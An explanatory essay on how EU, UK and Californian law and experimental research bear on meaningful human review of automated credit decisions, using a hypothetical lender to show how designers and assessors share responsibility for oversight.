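The GDPR makes a single organisation, the controller, responsible for arranging human review, while the AI Act divides that duty between the provider and the deployer. The Act's high-risk category includes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so it would normally cover a machine-learning model like the lender's.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, and identify any further measures the deployer should take. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay alert to automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. For remote biometric identification, the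 Act generally also requires two people to confirm each match.

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Effective oversight depends on both the provider and the deployer. If the provider supplies only a risk score, even a well-trained assessor cannot tell that the income figure leaves out a second job. A detailed breakdown would let the assessor see the error, but they would still lack the authority to correct it themselves if the lender made them ask a manager before every override.

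Both organisations have designers. The provider's engineers decide whether the software can show its reasons, and the lender's operations manager decides how many cases each assessor gets in a day. A lender that builds a model for its own use is both provider and deployer and has both sets of duties. Under Article 27, deployers of credit-scoring systems must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use. The assessment must describe how they will put human oversight into practice.

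None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them shortly before that date. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment, according to an article on the amendment in the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. EU legislators justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were not ready.

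The Act will apply to a system already on the market or in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. But a private lender could keep using an old model for years without Articles 14 and 26 applying. This gives the lender a reason to put off improvements, including improvements to what assessors see. The GDPR applies to the old model throughout.

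The amendment also weakened a duty that has applied since February 2025. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge to use AI systems sensibly. Now they have to take measures to support staff in developing it. A lender that offers its assessors a course can probably meet the new wording even if some of them learn little from it. From December 2027, Article 26(2) will go further for high-risk systems by requiring the people who oversee them to have the necessary competence.

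### Why design work does not count as review in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK version, which covered automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. The lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox describes the change in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

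A British lender can now generally let software refuse a loan without a human checking the decision first, as long as the decision does not rely on specially protected data, such as health information. The lender must give applicants information about such decisions and enable them to make representations, contest the result and obtain human intervention "on the part of the controller", in the words of the Act's chapter on *Data protection and privacy*. It can therefore have its assessors review refusals after applicants object instead of checking them beforehand. Fewer applicants would then benefit from the assessors' work, because many people who are wrongly refused never object.

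The new Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The last six words affect how responsibility is divided between designers and assessors. Even decisions that count as automated often involve people at some stage, as the law firm Burges Salmon notes in *Automated decision-making* (2026). At the lender, people chose the data, set the cut-off and tested the model. A company could argue that this work makes the resulting refusals partly human.

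The ICO, the British regulator, rejects that argument in its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). It does not count taking part in a system's design as meaningful human involvement in a decision. The law blog Inside Privacy also highlights this point in *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. Design takes place before there is a real case to decide. The lender's data scientist may have thought hard about applicants with two jobs, but cannot have considered whether this applicant's second job was missing from the file.

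The European guidelines on Article 22 treat a fine based purely on evidence from a speed camera as an automated decision, although people set the speed limit and the amount of the fine. Software that refuses everyone under 18 is similar, in that the managers who chose the rule have in effect decided all those cases in advance. Treating such decisions as automated seems right, because even a simple rule can go wrong in a single case, for example when someone has entered the wrong date of birth, and only a person who looks at that case can notice the error.

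Designers and assessors therefore cannot stand in for each other. However carefully the designers worked, the lender cannot count their work as human involvement in a particular refusal. Nor can diligent assessors make up for missing design work afterwards, because the impact assessment has to be ready before the processing starts, and the AI Act requires the provider to build in the means of oversight before it sells the system. One employee may do both jobs, but a credit manager who wrote the cut-off still has to open the applicant's file, like any other assessor, before the lender can call the refusal a human decision.

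Under the ICO's draft, whether an assessor's involvement is meaningful depends on when they step in, whether they can change the result, what training they have and whether they see the relevant data. *New ICO guidance on ADM*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, highlights the requirement that reviewers be trained and qualified, and the ICO's view that ad hoc spot checks are not enough. If the lender's assessors examined one refusal in 20, the other 19 would remain solely automated. Such sampling can still help the lender check the model's quality.

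Most of this is familiar. In 2019, the ICO wrote that reviewers need the "authority and competence" to go against a system's recommendations and should not routinely apply them. The regulator's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies the draft guidance, still cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, so clearer criteria have evidently not been enough to change practice.

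Article 22A is already binding, but the ICO's guidance is not settled. The ICO published a draft on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 29 May. It was still a draft in June, and the ICO does not appear to have issued a final version since. The ICO must also develop a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which will draw on the guidance. The government can make regulations that specify when human involvement counts as meaningful, so the ICO's interpretation may not be final.

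### California's conditions for a human reviewer

California's privacy regulations contain a more compact test. They apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition of human involvement in section 7001(e). The reviewer must:

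- understand what the output means and how it should inform the decision
- examine the output together with whatever else bears on the case
- be allowed to decide the case, or to change the result, on the strength of that examination.

If any of the conditions is not met, the decision counts as made without human involvement, as the law firm Kegler Brown explains. At the lender, an assessor who understands the score and may override it, but looks at nothing else, would fail the second condition. The first and third conditions depend largely on the designers, who decide on training and authority. The second depends on both the designers and the assessor, since the assessor has to do the analysis but needs the information and time to do it.

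A business whose reviewers meet the test falls outside the rules on automated decisions. As with Article 22, this gives businesses a reason to claim human involvement. An article on the Californian rules in the National Law Review predicts that relatively senior people will do the reviewing, because junior staff rarely have the authority to change a decision. That would be expensive for a lender with 300 recommended refusals a day. Because the test does not depend on job titles, it would be cheaper to give ordinary assessors real authority in writing.

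Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover lending decisions, but California's privacy law exempts personal data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. That Act covers much of the data a lender collects from borrowers, so the rules are likely to matter more to employers and landlords than to the lender. The lender can still use the three conditions as a quick check on its own arrangements.

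### How duties divide among employees

None of these laws determines which employee has to do what. The GDPR assigns tasks to the data protection officer, but the officer advises and monitors and does not run the review. The British rules require the controller to provide human intervention without specifying who within the organisation should do it. California sets conditions that the reviewer must meet but does not specify who must ensure that they are met.

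Article 26(3) of the AI Act explicitly leaves this choice to the deployer, preserving its "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when it puts oversight measures into practice. Providers of high-risk systems have less freedom, because Article 17 requires them to have a quality management system with an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff. The Act has no matching requirement for deployers, although they employ the assessors. A lender that buys its model could comply with Article 26(2) by training its assessors and giving them authority, and still have no document showing who set their caseload.

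Legislators have good reason to leave this choice to the organisation, because a bank with thousands of employees and a housing association with 12 cannot divide the work in the same way. If legislators named the responsible job title, they would often name the wrong one. But an organisation can comply on paper while the gaps between designers and assessors remain. The GDPR's duty to demonstrate compliance closes some of these gaps indirectly, because a controller that cannot say who checked the data feed will find it hard to prove that the check took place.

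### When an assessor can be personally liable

Fines under the GDPR normally fall on the controller, or on a company that processes data on its behalf. In a 2023 case about the German property company Deutsche Wohnen, the Court of Justice held that a regulator can fine a company without first identifying the individual who committed the breach. The company is liable for breaches by anyone who acts in the course of its business. In a 2024 case against the legal database company juris, the court held that a controller cannot avoid paying compensation merely by blaming a person who acted under its authority. So proving that an assessor had been careless would do little to help the lender defend such a claim.

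The AI Act's penalties apply to infringements by "operators", a term that covers providers, deployers, importers and other businesses in the supply chain. An employee who uses a system under the employer's authority is not the deployer, even if their job title is "operator".

These rules protect assessors from most fines under data protection and AI law, but not from all liability. An assessor who looks up a neighbour's loan file out of curiosity is no longer acting for the lender, and in the UK may be committing a criminal offence. Under anti-discrimination law, assessors can also be liable for their ordinary work. Britain's Equality Act 2010 can make an employee personally liable for unlawful discrimination for which the employer is also liable, unless the employee reasonably relied on the employer's statement that the act was lawful. An assessor who confirms a discriminatory refusal could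 in principle face such a claim, and this defence would then depend heavily on what the lender had told its staff about the model.

Employment law determines whether the lender can recover its losses from the assessor. In the Netherlands, an employee who causes damage while doing the job is generally not liable to the employer unless they acted intentionally or with deliberate recklessness. Clicking "confirm" too quickly to meet a high daily target is very unlikely to qualify, but confirming hundreds of refusals without reading them, despite repeated warnings and plenty of time, might. Other countries have different liability rules, and separate rules govern dismissal and professional discipline.

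If an assessor lacks the power or information to change a result, the decision has no meaningful human involvement under Article 22 or the Californian test, and the law treats it as automated. A lender that accepted this would be inconsistent if it then disciplined the assessor for making the wrong decision, but nothing in these laws expressly prevents it from doing so.

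## What designers must do and answer for

The lender can fairly blame an assessor only for a mistake the assessor had a real chance of avoiding. The designers largely determine that chance through the decisions they make before launch, starting with whether to have a human check at all. For each decision, they should be able to tell the accountable owner what they chose, which alternatives they rejected and why they expected their choice to work.

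### Whether a human check can work

Designers can leave a decision to people, leave it to the software or combine the two. Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, suggests asking how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how reliable the algorithm has proved in tests. Green would rely mainly on the software when the decision needs little judgement and the algorithm is reliable, and have people decide alone when it needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is unreliable. In cases between these, he would leave the decision to people unless research shows that adding the algorithm improves their decisions.

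By this test, the lender could let the software enforce a minimum age. Judging whether a person with irregular earnings can repay a loan is harder, and Green would want evidence that assessors do it better with the model than without it.

People must also be able to check the software's output. Organisations usually adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask those staff to find its mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this irony in 1983, and better software makes the problem worse. Organisations use AI systems only if they are very good at the task, as *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) points out, so the remaining errors are hard to spot. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites a study of recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel", in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they used a high-quality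 AI system.

According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), overseers can notice an error only if they have the relevant information, can pick it out and interpret it correctly. To act on the error, they need the authority and skill to intervene, and an intervention that is practical in the circumstances. The lender's check failed at the first step because no single file revealed the missing second incomes.

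Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish oversight of single outputs from oversight of patterns across many cases. The lender's designers should list the errors they expect and assign each to someone who could see it. An assessor can catch a misread payslip, but only someone who compares monthly totals will see a sudden fall in average recorded income.

Some decisions take effect too quickly for anyone to review them. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a post by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), cites access to a flight as one example. A lender that promises an answer within seconds has the same problem and must either give up the promise or accept that its refusals are automated.

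If a human check cannot work, the designers can improve the software, return the decision to people or automate openly. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of the British regulator's March 2026 findings on recruitment, gives employers a similar choice between real human involvement in every decision and automation with the legal safeguards. Keeping reviewers who cannot catch errors is worse than either, because managers and applicants will believe in a protection that does not exist.

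### Where the check comes

The Dutch authority, the AP, describes several possible positions for the assessor. The algorithm can produce a complete result that the assessor reviews before it takes effect, as at the lender. The algorithm can also provide information on one part of the decision and leave the rest to the assessor. People can also step in at several points, for instance by checking the data before the algorithm uses it and the result afterwards.

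Reviewing a finished recommendation takes the least work of these options and is easy to count. Its weakness, according to the AP, is that the decision has in effect already been made, although a thorough analysis at this stage can still be meaningful. If the lender's model only estimated what an applicant could afford each month, the assessor would have to make the decision. That would take longer, and two assessors might treat similar applicants differently. Checking the data first could catch errors that a finished score hides, but only if the assessor sees the original bank records.

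The designers also decide which cases reach the assessors. The lender sends assessors only recommended refusals, so they know before opening a file that the model has rated the applicant a bad risk. Nobody looks at the loans that the model wrongly approves. The AP suggests mixing in random cases that the algorithm did not select, so that assessors cannot blindly trust its selection. If the lender added 30 unmarked recommended approvals a day, assessors would have a tenth more work, but they could no longer be sure that the model had recommended refusing every applicant in the queue.

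### What the assessor sees, and in what order

The simplest screen shows the model's score above the application. Experiments have long given reason to doubt this layout. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Ben Green and Yiling Chen gave participants a file on a defendant awaiting trial, with or without an algorithmic risk score. Green reports that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but that people usually misjudge when to depart from it, and that his participants showed racial bias in how they used it. He and Chen later found that a score made people unknowingly give more weight to risk relative to other considerations. The participants were laypeople making simulated decisions, but the lender's assessors see much the same kind of score.

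The effect can be large among professionals. In the mammogram experiment that the EDPS cites, wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct readings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. To establish the system's credibility, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Because the researchers made up the suggestions, the figures do not predict how radiologists would do with a real product.

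Showing the score later should weaken its influence. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw a number either before or after the background information they needed for an estimate. On the index used, 0 means the estimate equalled the number, and 1 means it was as far from the number as the true value was. People who saw the number first averaged 0.51 and those who saw it afterwards averaged 0.68, so seeing it later reduced its influence but did not remove it.

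The designers can go further and make assessors record a provisional decision before the recommendation appears. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that these functions reduce overreliance on AI, but that people often find the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

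*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how people respond to AI advice after forming their own view. It reanalyses ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to rearrest. When the AI system wrongly contradicted a person's initial judgement, the person kept to it in 80% of cases. But people adopted correct suggestions that contradicted them only 34% of the time.

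Berger and colleagues propose having a person and the AI system judge each case independently, with a second person deciding when they disagree. They calculated that this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, but worse at stopping the AI's mistakes, because the second person rejected a wrong AI judgement in only 47% of disagreements. The method did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. Disagreements arose in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, which would mean 66 to 147 second reviews a day for the lender.

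*From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial with doctors, which suggests that it is not always better for people to form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on diagnostic cases, and those who saw it after forming their own scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Doctors without AI scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 87%.

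A high overall score may mean only that the assessors defer to a system that is usually right. The lender hired them to find the cases in which the model is wrong, so it has good reason to ask for their judgement before showing them the model's recommendation. This works only if the queue also contains recommended approvals, because otherwise the assessors will know the model's answer before they start.

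The evidence for adding an explanation to the score is weak. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, limited explanation. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, wrong AI suggestions led people into error whether they came as bare labels, with written reasons or with highlighted text. When the AI was wrong and gave only labels, tutors went wrong 66% of the time and laypeople 76%. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) found that showing the intermediate steps behind an answer did help on difficult tasks with misleading advice, although people's trust still did not match the system's actual performance.

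The lender's screen would be more useful if it listed each source of income beside the total instead of displaying "insufficient income", because the assessor could then compare the list with the payslips. But more detail is not always better. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people missed small but important errors in a long display of an AI agent's steps. With a redesigned display, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. Designers who ask assessors which screen they prefer may therefore choose one that makes them more confident without making them more accurate.

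Even colour and sorting can influence the result. The AP warns that a red risk score can suggest guilt, and that sorting people alphabetically by town could lead to more investigations of residents of Amsterdam than of Zoetermeer.

### Which facts outside the model count

If assessors see only what the model used, they can do little more than repeat its calculation. Designers can give them a fixed list of additional facts to consider, or let them look for anything relevant. A fixed list makes treatment more equal and decisions easier to check afterwards. An open search lets assessors consider circumstances that nobody foresaw, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job that starts next month.

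The AP favours a list that assessors can add to, including by contacting the person concerned. It also wants limits. Asking for more information can itself be a burden, and the answer may involve specially protected data, for instance if an applicant missed payments because of illness. Designers should decide in advance whether assessors may ask about this and what they may record.

Green doubts that people can make up for facts an algorithm leaves out, because they tend to concentrate on the factors it emphasises. If a model ignores something essential, he would change the model or stop using it. This argument works well for common circumstances, such as second jobs, which the lender should not expect its assessors to add by hand in file after file. It is less convincing for rare circumstances, since no model can include them all.

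The designers can also make the software refer cases it handles badly to a person. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that alerts a person when a claimant's declared income conflicts with their income records. If the lender's application form asks for total income, a similar alert would have revealed the missing second incomes within days.

### How an assessor overrides the model

An override can take one click, require a written reason or need a manager's approval. A single click makes disagreement easy. Requiring approval can prevent careless or biased overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the system easier than overriding it if confirming a refusal needs no approval. According to the EDPS, some local managers in the Polish employment offices discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

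Designers have some reason to be wary of unlimited discretion. Green cites studies of American judges who often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and who were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who apparently made more exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations tended to hire worse workers. It adds that such studies do not show that less discretion is always better. Green also mentions an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many erroneous scores.

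A sensible compromise is to ask assessors for a short reason both when they agree and when they disagree, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists among the known remedies. This makes both choices equally laborious and records what the assessor considered. It also takes time, and the record will be of little use if assessors can choose a stock phrase from a menu.

Designers must also decide what an override can change. If the only options are "confirm" and "reject", an assessor who finds a wrong income figure can reject the decision but cannot correct the data, so the same mistake may recur in the next application. The EDPS recommends that operators also have "stop-the-line" authority, the power to halt the whole system without reprisal when they suspect a wider fault. Without it, an assessor who notices the same mistake in several files can only keep correcting them one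 by one.

### How much time each case gets

Time pressure affects how many mistakes assessors make, and it is also likely to move their answers towards the model's. In an experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists adjusted their own estimates about halfway towards the AI's, and that the AI's influence grew under time pressure.

Designers often start with the staff they have and divide the work among them. The lender's ten assessors each have six hours a day for reviews, or 60 hours in total, which leaves 12 minutes for each of 300 cases. This calculation doesn't show whether 12 minutes is enough. To find out, the AP suggests going through the process with assessors several times.

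Suppose trials show that a careful review takes 15 minutes on average. The lender's 300 daily cases then need 75 hours of review. At six hours of review per assessor per day, the lender needs 13 assessors. The existing ten can properly review only 240 cases a day, which leaves 60 that they can't.

Whether the assessors hurry through the last 60 cases or take three minutes off every case, the case log will contain 300 decisions with a name beside each, so the shortfall will not be visible there. It is a design fault whoever signs the cases, because assessors cannot add the missing 15 hours. The AEPD gives a more extreme example, in which someone has to check 100 reports a day of 100 pages each, which works out at 21 pages a minute.

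The designers can ask for three more assessors, or improve the model so that it recommends fewer refusals. They can let applicants wait, but the backlog would grow by 60 cases a day and reach 1,200 after 20 working days. Where the law allows it, they can treat some refusals as automated and offer the required safeguards. They can also try to speed up reviews with a better screen, as long as a trial shows that assessors still catch as many errors.

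Thirteen assessors leave a margin of only three hours a day. If one is ill, the other 12 can review only 288 cases, which is too few. The earlier design choices add to the workload. With 30 recommended approvals in the queue and an extra minute per case to write a reason, the lender needs 88 hours a day, or 15 assessors. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks during oversight. If the six hours also have to cover phone calls and meetings, the calculation overestimates the time available for reviews.

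### Training, and the candidates marked red

The AP wants training to teach assessors which inputs matter most, how the output changes when they change and how often the algorithm is wrong. It also says trainers should not present the algorithm as infallible or steer assessors towards the organisation's interests. The EDPS recommends including real cases of system failure, because research has found that experiencing failures during training can reduce automation bias. Training on the lender's model should therefore include files in which the model was wrong, along with the evidence that would have revealed the error.

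Green cites research showing that automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify a system's output. Designers therefore probably can't make up for a bad screen or too many cases by instructing people to check the output.

In an ICO case study on recruitment, a tool rates each candidate red, amber or green and also gives the hiring manager the candidates' answers. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but in practice looks first at the green candidates, reviews some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the rejections of red candidates to be solely automated decisions, even though a person clicks the button.

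The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review low-scoring candidates. Employers could not consistently show how they prevented managers from relying too much on the scores when there were many applications. Successful candidates could therefore get a human decision while others applying for the same job got an automated one.

The ICO saw similar behaviour at many employers, so individual carelessness is a poor explanation for what these managers did. They had been told what to do, and a manager with ten candidates and a free afternoon would have no good excuse for skipping three. But the designers had chosen colours that showed managers whom they could ignore, and had let them reject people without reading their answers. The designers could have discovered the problem by checking which files managers opened.

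The main failure was therefore in the design, though the ICO does not divide the blame within a company. It expects employers to change their processes or apply the safeguards for automated decisions, and developers to review how they design and market their tools. Green similarly argues that leaders who adopt a flawed algorithm without evidence that staff can oversee it should not blame the staff for failing, but he would not make staff completely immune.

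The lender avoids part of the problem because its assessors are supposed to review every recommended refusal. But it could easily recreate the problem by sorting the queue by risk score, since assessors would then have the least time and energy for applicants at the bottom of the queue.

### A trial with real assessors

Before launch, the designers should test the complete arrangement with the people who will use it. The AP recommends finding out how much time assessors need, what knowledge they lack and which factors they think the algorithm is missing, and recording the results in the impact assessment. A trial can also compare designs, and *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends testing at least people working alone, people with an AI prediction and people with a prediction linked to its supporting evidence. Without a group working alone, the lender could not tell whether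 the model had made its assessors better or worse.

The designers should count wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals separately. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that showing people a recommendation changed how readily they said yes, though their overall performance looked the same. At the lender, an average score could hide a shift towards refusing people.

Green would require such evidence before an algorithm is used. In his survey of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, he found none that required a pre-deployment test of how people and the algorithm work together. He argues that oversight should be presumed not to work until the agency proposing it proves otherwise. The agency would run laboratory experiments, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, and publish its justification for democratic approval. Green wrote this for governments, and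 a private lender has no electorate to ask. But his reason for shifting the burden of proof applies to both, since either has less incentive to fix an algorithm if it merely assumes its reviewers will catch errors.

Some organisations may be unable to afford such proof. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) says that reliable test coverage is economically infeasible for most organisations that deploy AI agents, which carry out many steps and can fail in ways that nobody can list in advance. A loan model that produces one recommendation per application is much easier to test. If the lender gave its assessors 500 old applications at 15 minutes each, the trial would take 125 hours, or just over two days for the team of ten. That is little time for a process that handles 300 people a day, although a housing association with 12 employees might have to rely on evidence from a similar organisation.

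Rare errors are a more serious difficulty. If one recommended refusal in 1,000 contains a mistake that an assessor could find, a trial with 500 ordinary files will more likely than not contain none. Designers can instead plant errors. If they plant errors in 50 of the 500 files and the assessors catch 40, the detection rate is 80%, with an uncertainty range of roughly 67% to 89%. The rate in daily work will probably be lower, because the assessors know they are in a trial and an error in one of every ten files keeps them alert.

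Designers can also plant only the errors they have thought of. The lender could not have planted a change in the bank's file format if nobody there had imagined one. Green's standard therefore cannot be met in full, but this does not justify assuming that the assessors will catch errors the trial left out. The designers can claim the protection they have tested. For other errors they need a different safeguard, such as an automatic comparison of declared and recorded income or regular measurements after launch. If they name the assessors as the safeguard against an error that no assessor has ever been shown to catch, the designers should answer for that error when it gets through.

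## What assessors must do and answer for

Suppose the lender's designers have done their part. The lender has 15 assessors, who each have 16 minutes per file, and their queue includes some applications the model recommends approving. The screen lists every source of income the model used and shows the recommendation only after the assessor has recorded a provisional view. Whether an applicant gets a real review now depends on how the assessor uses those 16 minutes.

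### One review from start to finish

An assessor handling a loan application reads the file, forms a view, compares it with the model's output, looks for missing facts, decides, records the reasons and reports any patterns across cases. Only the assessor can answer for forming a view, deciding and giving honest reasons, because nobody else can do these things for them. The other steps depend partly on what the designers have provided.

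The applicant gives an income of €2,600 a month and fixed costs of €1,500 on the application form, but the bank data show one employer and an income of €1,900. The assessor has to open both documents and notice the difference. If the form were missing from the file, the designers would answer for that.

The assessor then writes that the loan looks affordable if the applicant really earns the other €700. It can be hard to stand by such a view once a score appears, because an impression is harder to explain than a number, even when the impression is right. The AP gives the example of an interviewer who thinks a job applicant lacks leadership qualities, but starts to doubt this after seeing that an algorithm rated the applicant a 9.

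The assessor then sees the model's recommendation to refuse for insufficient income, and has to find out why it differs from their own view. The applicant would have only €200 left on €1,900 a month but €900 on €2,600, so the disagreement depends on one fact that the model did not have. The assessor asks the applicant for a payslip from the second employer. This works only if the designers have given assessors a way to contact applicants and to put a case on hold without falling behind on their daily total.

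The payslip confirms the second job, and the assessor overrides the model's refusal. If the applicant had instead replied that the job ended last month, the assessor should have confirmed the refusal, and the review would have been just as good.

The assessor writes down the reason: "Second job, €700 a month, payslip seen, missing from bank data." An assessor who writes only "agree with model" has not given a reason. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes similar advice from Sokol, who wants doctors to be able to justify accepting or rejecting a recommendation on grounds other than that a system produced it.

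That afternoon, the same assessor finds another file that is missing a second income and reports both files. The assessor can answer for reporting what looked odd, but not for finding out how many other applicants the fault has affected. The designers must tell assessors beforehand whom to notify.

### When an assessor can fairly be held responsible

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that a person must meet to oversee a system effectively:

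- causal power: the person can change the system or its effects in a way that matters
- epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and how to prevent it
- self-control: the person can choose a course of action and carry it out, which takes attention and a sound state of mind
- fitting intentions: the person wants to do the job properly.

Sterz and colleagues argue that someone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the result, whatever their intentions. An assessor who meets these three conditions and refuses applicants because of their nationality is therefore a bad overseer but fully responsible. These conditions and the fourth, having the right intentions, are all matters of degree. Sterz and colleagues warn against equating their account with legal responsibility.

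Assessors get their causal power and epistemic access mainly from the designers. They contribute their expertise and the effort to use what they have. Sterz and colleagues also exclude "pseudo-options", which only seem to let a person change something. An override button would be a pseudo-option if a manager reversed every override.

Designers and assessors share responsibility for the assessor's self-control. If a job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the job is at fault. Assessors are more responsible for their own intentions, although the employer influences them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* suggests that a motivating job makes good intentions more likely, but notes that designers may be unable to stop someone who means harm. Conflicting roles can also undermine good intentions. If the lender paid its assessors a bonus for low default rates, they would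 have a personal reason to confirm doubtful refusals.

An assessor's fair share of responsibility depends on which condition is missing. Assessors who cannot change a refusal should not have to answer for it, but they can be held responsible for reporting one that looks wrong. Missing information excuses assessors only if they had no way to get it. If an assessor loses concentration in the sixth hour of a queue without breaks, the designers should answer for it. But an assessor who arrives at work drunk or acts with bad intentions should answer for that personally.

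A harder case is an assessor who knows that the review is a sham and keeps signing. On this account the assessor is not responsible for the refusals, because they have no real power to prevent them. But with each signature the assessor tells the applicant and the regulator that someone considered the case, knowing this is false. It seems fair to hold the assessor responsible for the false record, and to hold those who demanded it more responsible. The lender could make honesty easier by adding a third button, "not reviewed", for cases the assessor lacked the time or information to judge.

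The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues suggests that people feel responsible under much the same conditions. Participants who had only one action available felt less knowledgeable, less connected to the crash, and less responsible for it.

### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

It is fair to hold assessors responsible when the conditions are met, but their decisions may still be poor. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested professionals in hiring and lending and is the study closest to the lender's situation.

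The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, which stood for work performance, and decided how much invested money to pay back to a lender. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI system. The "generic" kind took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" kind ignored both attributes.

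Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. A third had advice from a generic system, a third had advice from a fair one, and a third had no advice. They earned more if an applicant they chose did well. The researchers told those with the generic system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic advice as readily as the fair advice, but they did not follow either very closely. Even when the system graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following the system every time. Without advice, they favoured women. The fair system removed this preference, and the generic one turned it into discrimination against women. The fair system did not reduce bias based on nationality.

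Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Their reluctance to follow the system still did not protect the women it marked down, because even weak influence can change who gets chosen when it pushes many decisions the same way. A high override rate at the lender would therefore not prove that its assessors were correcting a biased model. The researchers also say that professionals overrode the fair system partly to suit their own preferences. Those preferences affected choices no more with AI than without it, so the fair system apparently left existing bias in place without making it worse.

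The EDPS also reports that professionals put their company's interests ahead of fairness, but this finding has a weaker basis because it comes from interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers after the experiment. They saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. The group is too small to show how common this attitude is, but it is plausible among employees, and employers can exploit it. In an example from the AP, an intermediary that handles claims for insurers instructs its assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. An assessor who follows such an instruction is still responsible for unfair decisions, but whoever gave the instruction bears more of the responsibility.

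The volunteers also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They thought they contributed mainly by judging an applicant's specific situation. The experiment could not test this, because the volunteers saw only six characteristics for each applicant and could not ask for further evidence, such as a payslip.

### How easily wrong advice sways assessors

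Other experiments have found much stronger reliance on AI. *BiasLab* (2026) cites one in which people advised by a racially biased AI system chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, while people without AI chose equally across groups. The warning about discrimination may have made the professionals in Italy and Germany more cautious, but the experiments differed in other ways too.

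The 2023 mammogram experiment also showed strong reliance on wrong advice. However, *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the supposed AI system was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's treatment depended on the readings. The paper also cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. Assessors may therefore defer to a respected colleague just as easily as to an AI system.

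Experience offered more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, compared with 63% without the AI. Very experienced readers were as likely to call these scans unremarkable with the AI as without it. This shows that experts can resist false alarms, but three readers per group are too few to establish that they usually do.

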